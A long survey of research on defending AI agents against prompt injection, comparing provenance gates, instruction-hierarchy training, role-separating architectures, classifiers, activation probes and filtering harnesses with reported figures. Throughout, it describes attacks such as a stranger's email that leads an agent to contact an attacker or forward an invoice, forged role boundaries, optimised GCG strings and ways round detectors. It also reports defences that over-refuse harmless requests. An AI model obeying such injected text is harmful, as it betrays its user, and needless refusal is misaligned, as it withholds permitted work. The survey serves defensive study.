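A signature covers only the exact text that was signed, and agents constantly rewrite text. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, study attacks that exploit this. In their main example, an attacker sends an email that recommends a daily "health check" and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary of the email in its memory. Days later, the owner asks it to set up the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a job that contacts the attacker's address.

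Their defence keeps a record of sources outside the model. When an item *b* arrives, software gives it a set of tags τ(*b*) for the channel, person and device it came from. A second set, Π(*b*), holds every source that contributed to it. When the agent derives something new from items *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the result inherits all their tags:

Π(*f*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(*b*ᵢ) ∪ Π(*b*ᵢ))

The memory note therefore keeps the email's tag, and so does the tool call that the model writes after reading the note. Rewording the email doesn't remove the tag. Before any action with lasting or outside effects, a gate checks whether all the sources are in the owner's trusted set. If the software can't identify every source, the gate blocks the action outright. If every source is known but at least one isn't trusted, the gate blocks the action unless the owner has approved it. The approval covers a hash of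 the exact action, including its inputs and target, and works only once. It arrives through a separate channel that the model can't write to, so the model can't approve its own request.

Maloyan and Namiot also ran a small test of the alternative, putting a warning in the context. They gave an unnamed frontier model OpenClaw's security warning, the marked memory note and the owner's request. The model scheduled the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 runs, and in 7 of 10 runs of a two-stage version. It's hard to attribute the failure entirely to the model, since the owner did ask for the job but never saw the address. An approval screen would help only if the owner looked at it closely.

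The paper proves that the gate never lets through an action with an untrusted source unless the owner has approved that exact action. The proof depends on seven assumptions, including that the software monitors every read and write and that the model can't change the tags. The researchers' code passes 42 tests, but it connects only five of the ten required checkpoints, and those five are placed around simplified scheduling functions. They haven't deployed the gate or measured its effect on attacks or ordinary work.

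The gate could often interrupt the owner for approval, because it counts everything that has appeared in the model's context during the session as a source of the next action. Once the mail assistant has read the stranger's email, even a harmless reply to a colleague would need the owner's approval.

### Authentic and still harmful

Suppose the coordinator, not the worker, reads the stranger's email. The coordinator treats the forged request as the user's and sends the worker a task to forward the invoice. The coordinator's harness signs the task as usual. The message is harmful but authentic, and it passes the checks in the worker's harness: the signature is valid, the timestamp is recent, the nonce is new, and the coordinator has permission to request emails.

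Chen and colleagues measured this problem on synthetic office tasks. A coordinating model read a user's request and listed the mandatory requirements, each as a quotation and a rule that software could check. The harness signed the list. Other agents then proposed a decision, and software checked it against the list. In one attack, an intermediary rewrote a requirement after signing. In another, an extra line in the request, before signing, told the coordinator to change or omit a requirement. The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke the user's original requirements:

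| Model | Altered in transit, unsigned list | Altered in transit, signed list | No attack, signed list | Injected before signing, signed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

The zeros follow from how signatures work, because the harness rejects any list that has changed. The system completed none of the tasks with altered lists, so an attacker who can alter messages can still stop the work. In the last column, every harmful decision came from a list that was already wrong when the harness signed it. The reported runs used HMAC, but when Chen and colleagues re-signed the stored lists with Ed25519, all 129 lists from the injection tests still passed.

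Chen and colleagues then designed checks to run before signing, such as whether each requirement came from text the user wrote and whether the list of requirements was complete. In an offline test on the recorded runs, these checks blocked every harmful decision caused by the injected lines, but they also refused 45.8% of harmless requests on Qwen3-8B, 11.1% on gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% on gemma-4-12b. These results are a best case, because the checks' word lists came partly from the attacks' fixed wording.

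*PCM* (2026) proposes that agents attach evidence for their claims. A service that the agent cannot control signs and logs the agent's tool calls, and each message includes the log records that support it. If the coordinator invented an address lookup, the missing record would expose it. But if the coordinator claimed that an email had asked for the invoice, the log would confirm the claim.

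## Can models be trained or built to respect sources?

The coordinator's message was harmful despite its valid signature, because its model had mistaken a stranger's request for the user's. Developers have to change the model to prevent this mistake. They can train it on examples that reward acting on role labels, or alter its architecture so that every token carries a mark of its source that no text can imitate. Both approaches make ordinary injections less successful, but attackers who optimise their text against a trained model often still succeed.

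### How hierarchy training data are made

A training example for the instruction hierarchy contains instructions at two or more levels and a desired response. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) summarises the original training method of Wallace and colleagues (2024). The model learns to follow both instructions in aligned examples, where they are compatible, and to ignore the lower-ranked one in conflicting examples, where it asks for the opposite of the higher one or for an unrelated task.

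Suppose the mail assistant's system message requires answers in English. If the user asks for a short summary, the model should give a short summary in English. If the user asks for French, it should still answer in English. A model trained only on requests that conflict with the system message could score perfectly by ignoring users altogether.

Later datasets differ mostly in how developers produce and check the responses. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) starts from tasks with checkable constraints, puts the constraints in the system prompt and the task in the user message, and adds conflicting versions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy* pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each to produce one preferred and one rejected response.

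Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, write the rule itself as mathematics. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy role *i*, counting down from the system. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only when it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule wouldn't stop the invoice theft. An assistant can summarise the mail and also forward an invoice, so the two requests don't conflict unless the system or the user has prohibited acting on emails. The training methods StruQ and SecAlign use a stricter rule, under which the model ignores every instruction in the data.

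### OpenAI's hierarchy training in 2026

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely:

1. A language model writes a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a Python program that checks whether a response obeys it. It leaves a blank for the lower-ranking message.
2. An attacking model without safety guardrails drafts a message for the blank, tries it on the current GPT-5-Mini, reads the checker's verdict and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries.
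3. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times, and the checker scores each answer.
4. Training adjusts GPT-5-Mini towards the answers that passed. The attacking model then faces a stronger opponent in the next round.

The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure reflects wrong priorities and not a lack of skill. Some contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message has declared public, and refusing these counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness on safety-related requests from 77.3% to 61.3%.

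With all the tasks included, the results were as follows:

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Injections resisted, internal agent test | 44% | 100% |
| Attacks resisted, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Science questions, GPQA Diamond | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
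| Success of adaptive human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The perfect score on the agent test was measured against a fixed set of attacks. The human attackers, 127 paid workers competing for bounties, could revise their attempts. They attacked the dataset's own tasks, not an agent reading mail, and made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 before training. When a second copy of the model checked each answer, their success rate fell to 7.1%. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished defender, and the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

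In one test, the attacker's messages contained fake system messages that gave the attacker authority, and the trained model resisted these better than the original did. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, although several use outside benchmarks. The closest independent evidence concerns a different model, GPT-5.4, which obeyed forged user turns almost as often as real ones in Edelman and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments didn't test this training, but their result is a reason to test it independently.

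### StruQ and the preference objective of SecAlign

StruQ, short for structured queries, combines an unforgeable boundary with training. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains that developers reserve special tokens to separate instructions from data, and a filter removes those tokens from incoming text. They then fine-tune a base model on clean examples and on examples where the data contains a planted instruction that the model should ignore. Known hand-written attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time.

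Optimised attacks succeeded much more often. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses a model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the attacker's desired response more likely. It succeeded against StruQ in about 60% of cases. An attacker needs the model's weights to run GCG, but anyone can download those for an open-weight model.

*SecAlign* (2024) replaced StruQ's fine-tuning with preference optimisation, which shows the model a bad response as well as a good one. Each training example has three parts:

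- *x* is the input, such as a request to summarise an email in which the developer has planted an instruction to write a poem about trains.
- *y*⁺ is the desirable response, here the summary.
- *y*⁻ is the undesirable response, here the poem.

Training minimises the loss

*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the ratios count. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the summary becomes more likely than it was for the original model, or the poem less likely. Once the gap between them is wide, the loss is close to zero and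 the pressure to change fades.

### Meta-SecAlign and the last-instruction shortcut

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that SecAlign made a larger model unusable for agent work. SecAlign's training data always placed the planted instruction at the end of the input, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In *AgentDojo*, that is often the user's request, because the system message before it also contains instructions. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the model returned an empty answer.

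Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. It also uses the original model to write both responses, so that training doesn't push the model towards another model's style. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDojo* tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web tasks completed, no attack (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
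| Attack success, *AgentDojo* | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attack success, GCG on AlpacaFarm | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's zero attack success rate in *AgentDojo* is weak evidence that it resists attacks, because that model did almost nothing. Meta-SecAlign's increase in completed tasks is specific to this Llama model, which often failed to produce a working tool call before the training. On Qwen3.6-27B, completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, and attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

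A model trained to ignore instructions in data might also mishandle harmless text that contains them. Chen and colleagues asked the 70B model to reword imperative sentences without carrying them out. It did so correctly 78.9% of the time after training, compared with 19.8% before. This suggests that the training didn't make the model worse at handling such text, but the test doesn't cover cases where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in data, such as packing instructions in an email.

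The main reservation comes from the last row of the table, where GCG still succeeded in nearly half of its attempts on the 70B model and in 20.7% on the 8B version. Chen and colleagues say that search-based attacks and attackers trained by reinforcement learning also still succeed, though they give no rates, and they conclude that prompt injection "is not solved".

One in ten of Meta-SecAlign's training examples contains a forged boundary, in the form of an imitation reply followed by a new instruction, and its test attacks include fake delimiters. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested a subtler forgery on StruQ and SecAlign, building the boundary from ordinary tokens whose vectors lie closest to those of the reserved tokens, much as Zhan and colleagues later did. On one benchmark, this raised GCG's success rate by about 20 percentage points against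 both defences but did not help a hand-written attack.

According to *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), early checkpoints from training to resist injection keep much of the original model's vulnerability. A developer who stops training early to preserve the model's usefulness may therefore lose some protection.

### Models that learn task type or position instead of role

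A good score against injections doesn't prove that a model attends to roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this on GPT-3.5. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and a line telling it to ignore those limits appeared in either the user message or the system message. A model that respects roles should refuse in the first case and comply in the second. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. After fine-tuning on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' recipe, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. It had learned to refuse whenever the line appeared, in either message.

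Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read either as data or as a request. They found two shortcuts:

- **Task type.** When they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the output hardly changed. The model had learned which kinds of task to obey, such as grammar checks. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of hijacking attempts it resisted from 33% to 72%.
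- **Position.** The retrained model favoured whatever stood nearest the start of the context. In a simple test, general remarks placed before the system's main instruction cut its score from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the position numbers of the instruction, without adding any text, also weakened it.

The position shortcut matters in practice because many real system prompts open with general remarks. Developers can patch each shortcut with more varied training data, but Wang and colleagues expect new ones to appear. Results from Edelman and colleagues support that expectation, since their fine-tuned models resisted one kind of cue but not the other.

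### Gaps in position numbers

Wang and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to a weak signal of who wrote the text. In an ordinary chat template, a few control tokens mark the role, but the hundreds of tokens between them carry no marker of their own. The remedy is to mark every token with its source. The harness already has this information, such as whether text came from the user or an email, and can pass it to the model separately from the words.

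One method changes the position numbers that tell a model the order of the tokens. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token gets position *k* + 1 + *d* instead of *k* + 1, with *d* set to 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same. An attacker can write any words in the user message but can't give them position numbers on the system side of the gap.

On Llama-3-8B, with the original training data, this raised the share of resisted attempts to extract the system prompt from 33% to 62%. The share of resisted hijacking attempts rose only from 33% to 37%, and performance on one other attack set fell from 90% to 85%. Training the control tokens' own vectors instead made almost no difference. The models still judged ordinary correct and incorrect passwords accurately 96–97% of the time, compared with 98% after standard fine-tuning. The study covered only two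 roles, system and user, and did not test an agent with a dozen tool results.

### Segment embeddings and ASIDE

Segment embeddings, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, add a role vector to every token. If *E*(*t*) is the usual vector for token *t*, the model receives

*v* = *E*(*t*) + *s*ᵣ

where *s*ᵣ is a learned vector for role *r*. The word "forward" then enters the model as one vector in the user's request and as another in an email.

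*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees instead of adding anything to them. The rotation swaps the two numbers in each consecutive pair and changes the sign of one, so (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄) becomes (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃). The rotation is fixed, and the model learns what it means during ordinary instruction training.

They compared both designs with ordinary versions of six open-weight models, using no examples of attacks in training. On one set of indirect injections hidden in emails, tables and web text, ASIDE cut average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a set derived from StruQ's attacks, it cut the average from 45.6% to 28.1%. The gains varied by model, with attack success falling from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3-8B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. On average, segment embeddings barely improved on the ordinary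 models.

Probes suggest this is because ASIDE keeps instructions and data more distinct throughout the model's layers. With segment embeddings, a simple classifier could tell the two apart perfectly in the first layer, but in later layers it did little better than on an ordinary model. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the vectors used for instructions instead of those used for data, the ASIDE model followed almost twice as many injected instructions, so the rotation itself provides some of the protection.

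Findings differ on whether ASIDE makes models less useful. Zverev and colleagues found little change in answer quality, except on one measure for Mistral-7B. In Yang and colleagues' tokenizer experiments, the ASIDE model scored 11.4 points lower on ordinary tasks.

### A separate stream for each role

In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace the single sequence with a table that has one column, or stream, per role. At each step, their model reads one token from every input stream and writes one token in every output stream. Each stream has its own position count and its own learned vector, and each token can draw on everything at earlier steps in any stream. The format doesn't need control tokens to separate roles, so the text of an email stays in its own stream and can't fake a boundary to pass as another role.

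On Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams cut the success rate of StruQ's attacks to 42.2%, from 76.0% for a single-stream model trained on the same data. ASIDE cut it by a similar proportion on the same base model, from 60.3% to 34.7%, but the different starting points rule out a close comparison. Attempts to extract a hidden password still succeeded 96.2% of the time, down from 97.6%. Instruction-following scores stayed about level on this model and rose on a smaller one. A combined score for safe and helpful answers also rose, so the model wasn't simply refusing more.

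The security tests used three streams, for the system, the user and the assistant, and the attacks arrived in the user's stream, so the tests don't show whether a model can separate an email's text from the user's request. Su and colleagues sketch a further stream for documents, which the mail assistant would need.

### Provenance-Aware Transformers

The design in *Origin Is All You Need* goes furthest, because it also restricts what the model reads. The application gives each token one of four origin labels: system, the model's own output, user or other trusted text, and untrusted text. The model adds a vector for the label, as segment embeddings do. It then changes attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The attention score between tokens *i* and *j* becomes

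*a*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

The first term is the usual comparison of the two tokens' contents, where *d* is the length of the vectors. The second depends only on their labels. Before the final stage of training, it is initialised to a strongly negative value wherever the model's output or the user's text would draw on untrusted text. An attacker can change the words, and therefore *k*ⱼ, but not the label.

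On Llama-3-8B, attack success rates fell from 17–33% to below 1% on all four test sets. GCG succeeded 1.4% of the time, down from 50.7%, and a second attack optimised with full access to the weights succeeded 1.6% of the time. With training on the same data but without the new components, these two attacks succeeded 3.2% and 19.7% of the time. When the researchers set the attention term to zero, attacks on the main test set succeeded 72% of the time, more often than on the undefended model. A judge model preferred the defended Llama's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time (50% would be parity). The figure was 60.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 42.7% for Mistral-7B.

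These are the best results against optimised attacks of any method here, but the training data make the problem easier than it is in practice. In those examples, only the injected sentence has the untrusted label, while the document around it counts as trusted. A real harness can identify an email as external, but not which sentence in it is malicious. If it labels the whole email untrusted, the model can hardly read the message the user wants summarised. The paper acknowledges that legitimate text with this label is suppressed "just as unconditionally" as an injection. The comparison of answers used general prompts, so it doesn't measure that loss.

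### Forged boundaries and who can apply each design

Few of these designs have faced the attack that matters most for spoofing. The results on forged turns in the table come from Yang and colleagues' experiments with a standard tokenizer:

| Design | What the attacker can't write | Forged boundaries | Optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position gap | A token's position number | No separate result | Not tested |
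| Segment embeddings | The role vector | Obeyed 26.0% of forged user turns | None in the comparison with ASIDE |
| ASIDE | The rotation | Obeyed almost none | None in the main experiments |
| Separate streams | The stream a token arrives in | No separate result in the main experiments | None in the main experiments |
| Provenance-Aware Transformers | The origin label and its effect on attention | No separate result | 1.4% and 1.6% success |

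The segment-embedding row shows that a source label the attacker can't write isn't enough to stop spoofing. The model still obeyed about a quarter of the forged turns, even though every token in them carried the correct role vector.

Most of the methods in this section require access to the weights. Someone who runs an open-weight model can do the training, which need not take much computing power. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned each model in at most three hours on eight high-end processors. They could also download Meta-SecAlign's released weights and blend them with the original model's to trade some protection for usefulness. The architectural designs also need modified software that gives the model each token's role along with the text. Customers of a hosted model can't change its architecture, though the provider may let them fine-tune it on their own examples, as Wang and colleagues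 did with GPT-3.5. Otherwise, they can put the email in the tool role, which the provider's training uses for untrusted text, and rely on the provider for any further protection.

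## Can injected text be detected or removed before the agent reads it?

Even with a hosted model, the customer's harness receives every tool result before the model does. A filter in the harness could remove a stranger's forged request, so the model couldn't mistake it for the user's. The filter must also keep the rest of the mail.

### Block, delete or extract

Suppose the stranger's email is the third of five in one tool result. Software can respond in three ways:

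| Action | What the agent then reads | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Block the whole input | An error message in place of the stranger's email, or of all five | Every false alarm costs the user real mail |
| Delete the suspect span | All five emails without the forged request | The filter must find where the forgery starts and ends |
| Extract only the data the task needs | A few checked values, such as senders and dates | A summary needs free text, which is where the forgery is |

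Blocking needs only a yes-or-no verdict, but it also lets the stranger suppress mail, since one suspicious sentence could make the harness discard the other four emails too. Extraction doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If the user had only asked what time a colleague wants to meet, the agent would need just a time of day, and a forged request wouldn't fit that format.

### Text classifiers

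A text classifier reads a tool result and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the harness blocks the text. Developers usually make these classifiers by fine-tuning a small language model on clean and injected examples. *PISmith* (2026), a study of automated attacks, describes several. Meta fine-tuned PromptGuard from a small model called DeBERTa. PIGuard includes a correction for flagging too much clean text. DataSentinel's developers trained it against an attacker who tries to evade it.

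Three research groups tested another DeBERTa classifier, from the company ProtectAI, on *AgentDojo* as a comparison for defences of their own. They are Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*; Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*; and Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*. The table shows results without and with the classifier. The groups used different attacks, so the rows aren't comparable with one another:

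| Tested by | Agent model | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 83.5% → 37.1% | 29.8% → 6.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 85.6% → 54.6% | 33.2% → 17.9% |
| Lim and colleagues | Average of three models | 54.0% → 33.2% | 30.5% → 6.0% |

In every row, the agent failed more than a third of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete. Zhang and colleagues found that the classifier interfered with 61–65% of harmless tasks, depending on the agent's model. A task can involve several tool results, and a false alarm on any one of them may be enough to make the task fail.

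The classifier's success also depended on the attack's wording. Short, blunt commands modelled on those in InjecAgent never got past it. Attacks written like documentation, which named a tool and its arguments, succeeded in 15.0% of cases on GPT-4o, 33.6% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 40.7% on Qwen3-Max. Attackers can therefore search for wording that a classifier scores as harmless, as *AutoDojo* did against PIGuard.

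### Classifiers on internal activations

A detector can also use the activations that the agent's own model computes as it processes a tool result. The developer records activations for clean and injected text and trains a linear probe to tell them apart. This check happens after the model has read the tool result but before it acts on it. The probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but only whoever runs the model can access them. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

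A probe trained this way still learns from examples of attacks, so it may miss attacks unlike those examples. Edelman and colleagues saw this when they trained probes only on injections that imitate the style of another role. On a test set that also included fake message boundaries, these probes did worse than probes trained on both kinds of attack.

### Comparing the true role with the model's

Defenders have an unusual advantage against role spoofing because the software that runs the model has a record of which message each token belongs to, and therefore of its true role. If the software could also measure which role the model has assigned to the token internally, any mismatch would reveal a successful forgery, even if the attack were not on a list of known ones.

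Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage, since Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B answered wrongly exactly when a forgery had fooled them. But an attacker who anticipates the question can tell the model to attribute every message to a tool. When the injected text included that instruction, the method caught none of the forgeries on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. Asking about every passage would also be slow.

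They then trained a linear probe to predict, for each token, whether it belonged to a tool result. The training data contained no attacks and no meaningful text:

1. They generated conversations with the model's real control tokens and a plausible order of user, assistant and tool turns.
2. They filled the turns with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.
3. They ran the conversations through the model and recorded the activations from every layer.
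4. They trained the probe to separate tokens in tool results from tokens in user and assistant turns, using about 87,000 conversations.

Random tokens may have worked best because they have no style. A probe trained on them can't learn to tell tool results from user messages by how they are written, so it has to rely on whatever the model computes about roles. Ye and colleagues trained their role probes on single messages of ordinary web text. Edelman and colleagues built more than 100 versions of that design for each model, but even the best version detected fewer forgeries than their own probe.

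A tool result's score is the highest probe reading on any of its tokens, so an attacker can't hide a forgery by surrounding it with harmless text. The test covered about 2,150 clean runs and conversations, and several thousand injected runs per model. The injected runs included only forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. At false positive rates from 0 to 1%, the probes detected more forgeries than any of the alternatives, including probes trained on realistic injections much like those in the test. For both models, they caught over 99% of forgeries with no false positives. They also caught every forgery that told the model to lie about its source.

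These are excellent results, but zero false alarms in 2,150 clean cases is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 700. The test covered only two open-weight models, and the forgeries were designed to fool the model or the questioning method, not the probe. An attacker with the model's weights could search for text that the model treats as the user's while the probe's reading stays low.

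The probe also can't detect an injection that doesn't spoof a role. If the stranger's email openly presents forwarding the invoice as a necessary step in preparing the summary, the model may obey while correctly attributing the text to a tool. The probe then detects nothing, because the assigned role matches the true one. A fake tool result inside a real one should go undetected for the same reason. Whether the probe would detect forged system notices is uncertain, because the training labels covered only user, assistant and tool text.

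### Filters that use another language model

*PromptArmor* (2025) removes injected text as well as detecting it. The harness sends the tool result to a second, general-purpose language model and asks whether it contains an injection and, if so, which part. Software then finds the reported passage by approximate matching and deletes it. In the mail example, the agent would receive the small talk and the other four emails. DataFilter, another defence that *PISmith* describes, also removes content it classifies as potentially malicious.

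*PromptArmor* makes a reasonable case for using a second model as a filter. Many injections contain obvious commands or harmful requests. When one doesn't, the filter can compare the text with the user's task and flag anything unrelated, such as an instruction to forward an invoice when the user asked for a summary. But the filter reads the attacker's text too, and wording that fools the agent's model may also fool the filter's. If the filter has no tools of its own, fooling it only gets the text through to the agent.

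### Passing on only the data the agent asked for

Yu and colleagues start from the observation that tools often return far more than an agent needs. An agent that wants a colleague's email address may receive a whole contact record, including a comments field where an attacker could write. Their method, ParseData, works as follows:

1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the harness asks a language model what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. An address must look like an address, and an age must lie between 0 and 120.
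2. The harness runs the tool but doesn't show the result to the agent.
3. A language model extracts the smallest set of data that fits the description.
4. The agent receives only that data.

For the mail summary, the agent needs the full text of the emails, so extraction may leave the forgery in. Yu and colleagues added a second module, CheckTool, for such cases. It gives the text to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model doesn't, the text goes to the agent. If the stranger's email triggers an attempt to send mail, CheckTool either rejects the text or has the model delete whatever triggered the call.

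The table shows results on *AgentDojo* without a defence and with both modules, using the strongest of three standard attacks:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% → 48.5% | 56.3% → 52.4% | 26.5% → 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5% → 28.9% | 35.1% → 26.0% | 22.2% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% → 45.4% | 66.0% → 47.4% | 29.8% → 0.1% |

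Attacks almost never succeeded, but the defence reduced the number of tasks the agents completed without an attack by between a fifth and nearly half. On two of the models, the defended agent completed a larger share of tasks under attack than without one. Yu and colleagues attribute this to mistakes caused by the extra processing when there is no attack to remove. The mix of tasks may also matter, since office tasks make up 40 of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks but 560 of its 949 attacked ones.

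CheckTool caused much of the loss in benign utility on Qwen3-32B. Benign utility was 42.3% with CheckTool alone and 63.9% with ParseData alone. It was 72.2% when ParseData could also see the full conversation, and attack success in that setting averaged 0.7% over four conditions, one of which had no attack. Yu and colleagues found that models that reason more were more likely to mistake ordinary data for a trigger and delete something the task needed.

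Format checks can't detect a false value that has the right format. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send a payment to a doctor, and a planted note gives the attacker's address as the doctor's, the address is correctly formatted and the assistant makes no unexpected tool call. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this attack gets past both modules.

### Re-running a step to find what caused it

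The request to forward an invoice is suspicious only if it came from the email. A user might have asked for exactly the same action. AgentSentry, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, therefore tests whether the agent's next action depends on the suspect text. After each tool result, the harness saves the agent's state and repeats the next step several times without carrying out any action:

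1. It runs the step normally, and the model proposes forwarding the invoice.
2. It replaces the user's request with a fixed audit question, which asks whether the tool result tries to control the agent. The model quotes the forged request and names the action it calls for.
3. Software deletes the quoted passage from a copy of the emails.
4. It repeats both runs with the cleaned copy.

Let *a* be the action the agent is about to take and *b* the action that the audit question uncovered. AgentSentry computes two differences:

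*S*ᴸ = *p*(*a* | user's request, original text) − *p*(*a* | user's request, cleaned text)

*S*ᴹ = *p*(*b* | audit question, original text) − *p*(*b* | audit question, cleaned text)

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the model proposes that action with the same tool and arguments. With one run per condition, *p* is either 0 or 1. AgentSentry intervenes if both differences are above zero. In the mail example, both equal 1 because the model stops proposing to forward the invoice once the passage is gone. If the user had asked to send the invoice to that address, the model would still propose sending it after the deletion, so *S*ᴸ would be 0 and this test would raise no alarm.

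Some injections take effect only after several steps, so AgentSentry also checks whether influence over the agent shifts from the user to outside text across three consecutive tool results. It also looks for actions that earlier text requested. If it raises an alarm, the agent continues from a cleaned version of the text instead of stopping.

Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread mail, forward it to an attacker and delete the evidence. The audit question revealed these instructions at the first tool result, but AgentSentry did not intervene because the agent was still doing what the user wanted, looking up a contact and creating a lunch event. At the third tool result, the agent proposed reading the unread mail, which it did not propose when the entry was clean. AgentSentry then intervened, and the agent finished creating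 the lunch event without accessing the mail.

On *AgentDojo*, averaged over three kinds of attack, the results without and with AgentSentry were:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 76.3% | 50.4% → 74.1% | 26.2% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.2% → 75.3% | 40.2% → 71.7% | 38.9% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.6% → 80.4% | 57.7% → 82.5% | 33.2% → 0% |

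AgentSentry intervened in only 2–5% of harmless tasks, but it raised the average time for a harmless task on Qwen3-Max from 17 to 38 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues compared deleting the text a detector flagged with ending the task at each alarm, using the same detector and Qwen3-Max on 560 attacked office tasks. No attack succeeded either way, but utility under attack was 92.3% with deletion and 55.4% when the task was ended.

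AgentSentry did less well on harder tests. Eleven attacks succeeded in 96 workflows where the harmful effect came many steps after the injection or where the attacker had spread the injection over several sources. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 36 attacks aimed at AgentSentry's mechanisms. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also worked against AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. Yu and colleagues report the same weakness in format checks.

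### Rules combined with a check on targets

AgentSentry and the model-based filters need extra model calls. SPILLWAY, from Lim and colleagues, removes text with fixed rules and no model. The rules delete forged role headers and chat turns, and three other kinds of text:

- any passage inside the tags that *AgentDojo* puts around its standard attack;
- text that addresses the agent about its task or answer, or dictates a tool call;
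- a claim that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account.

A separate check then tests the destination of each action. It allows a recipient or account if the user named it, or if a trusted tool returned it in a dedicated field, such as the sender of an email. It rejects an address that appears only in the body of an email, apart from some fixed exceptions. A second language model may allow certain refused actions, but never one whose target was in the deleted text.

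Across three models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-8B) and *AgentDojo*'s four environments, average attack success fell from 30.5% to zero. Utility fell from 54.0% to 52.2% without attacks but rose from 41.7% to 47.4% under attack. Against Chang and colleagues' forged chat templates, attack success on Qwen3-8B fell to zero from 24.5% in the office environment and 64.8% in Slack.

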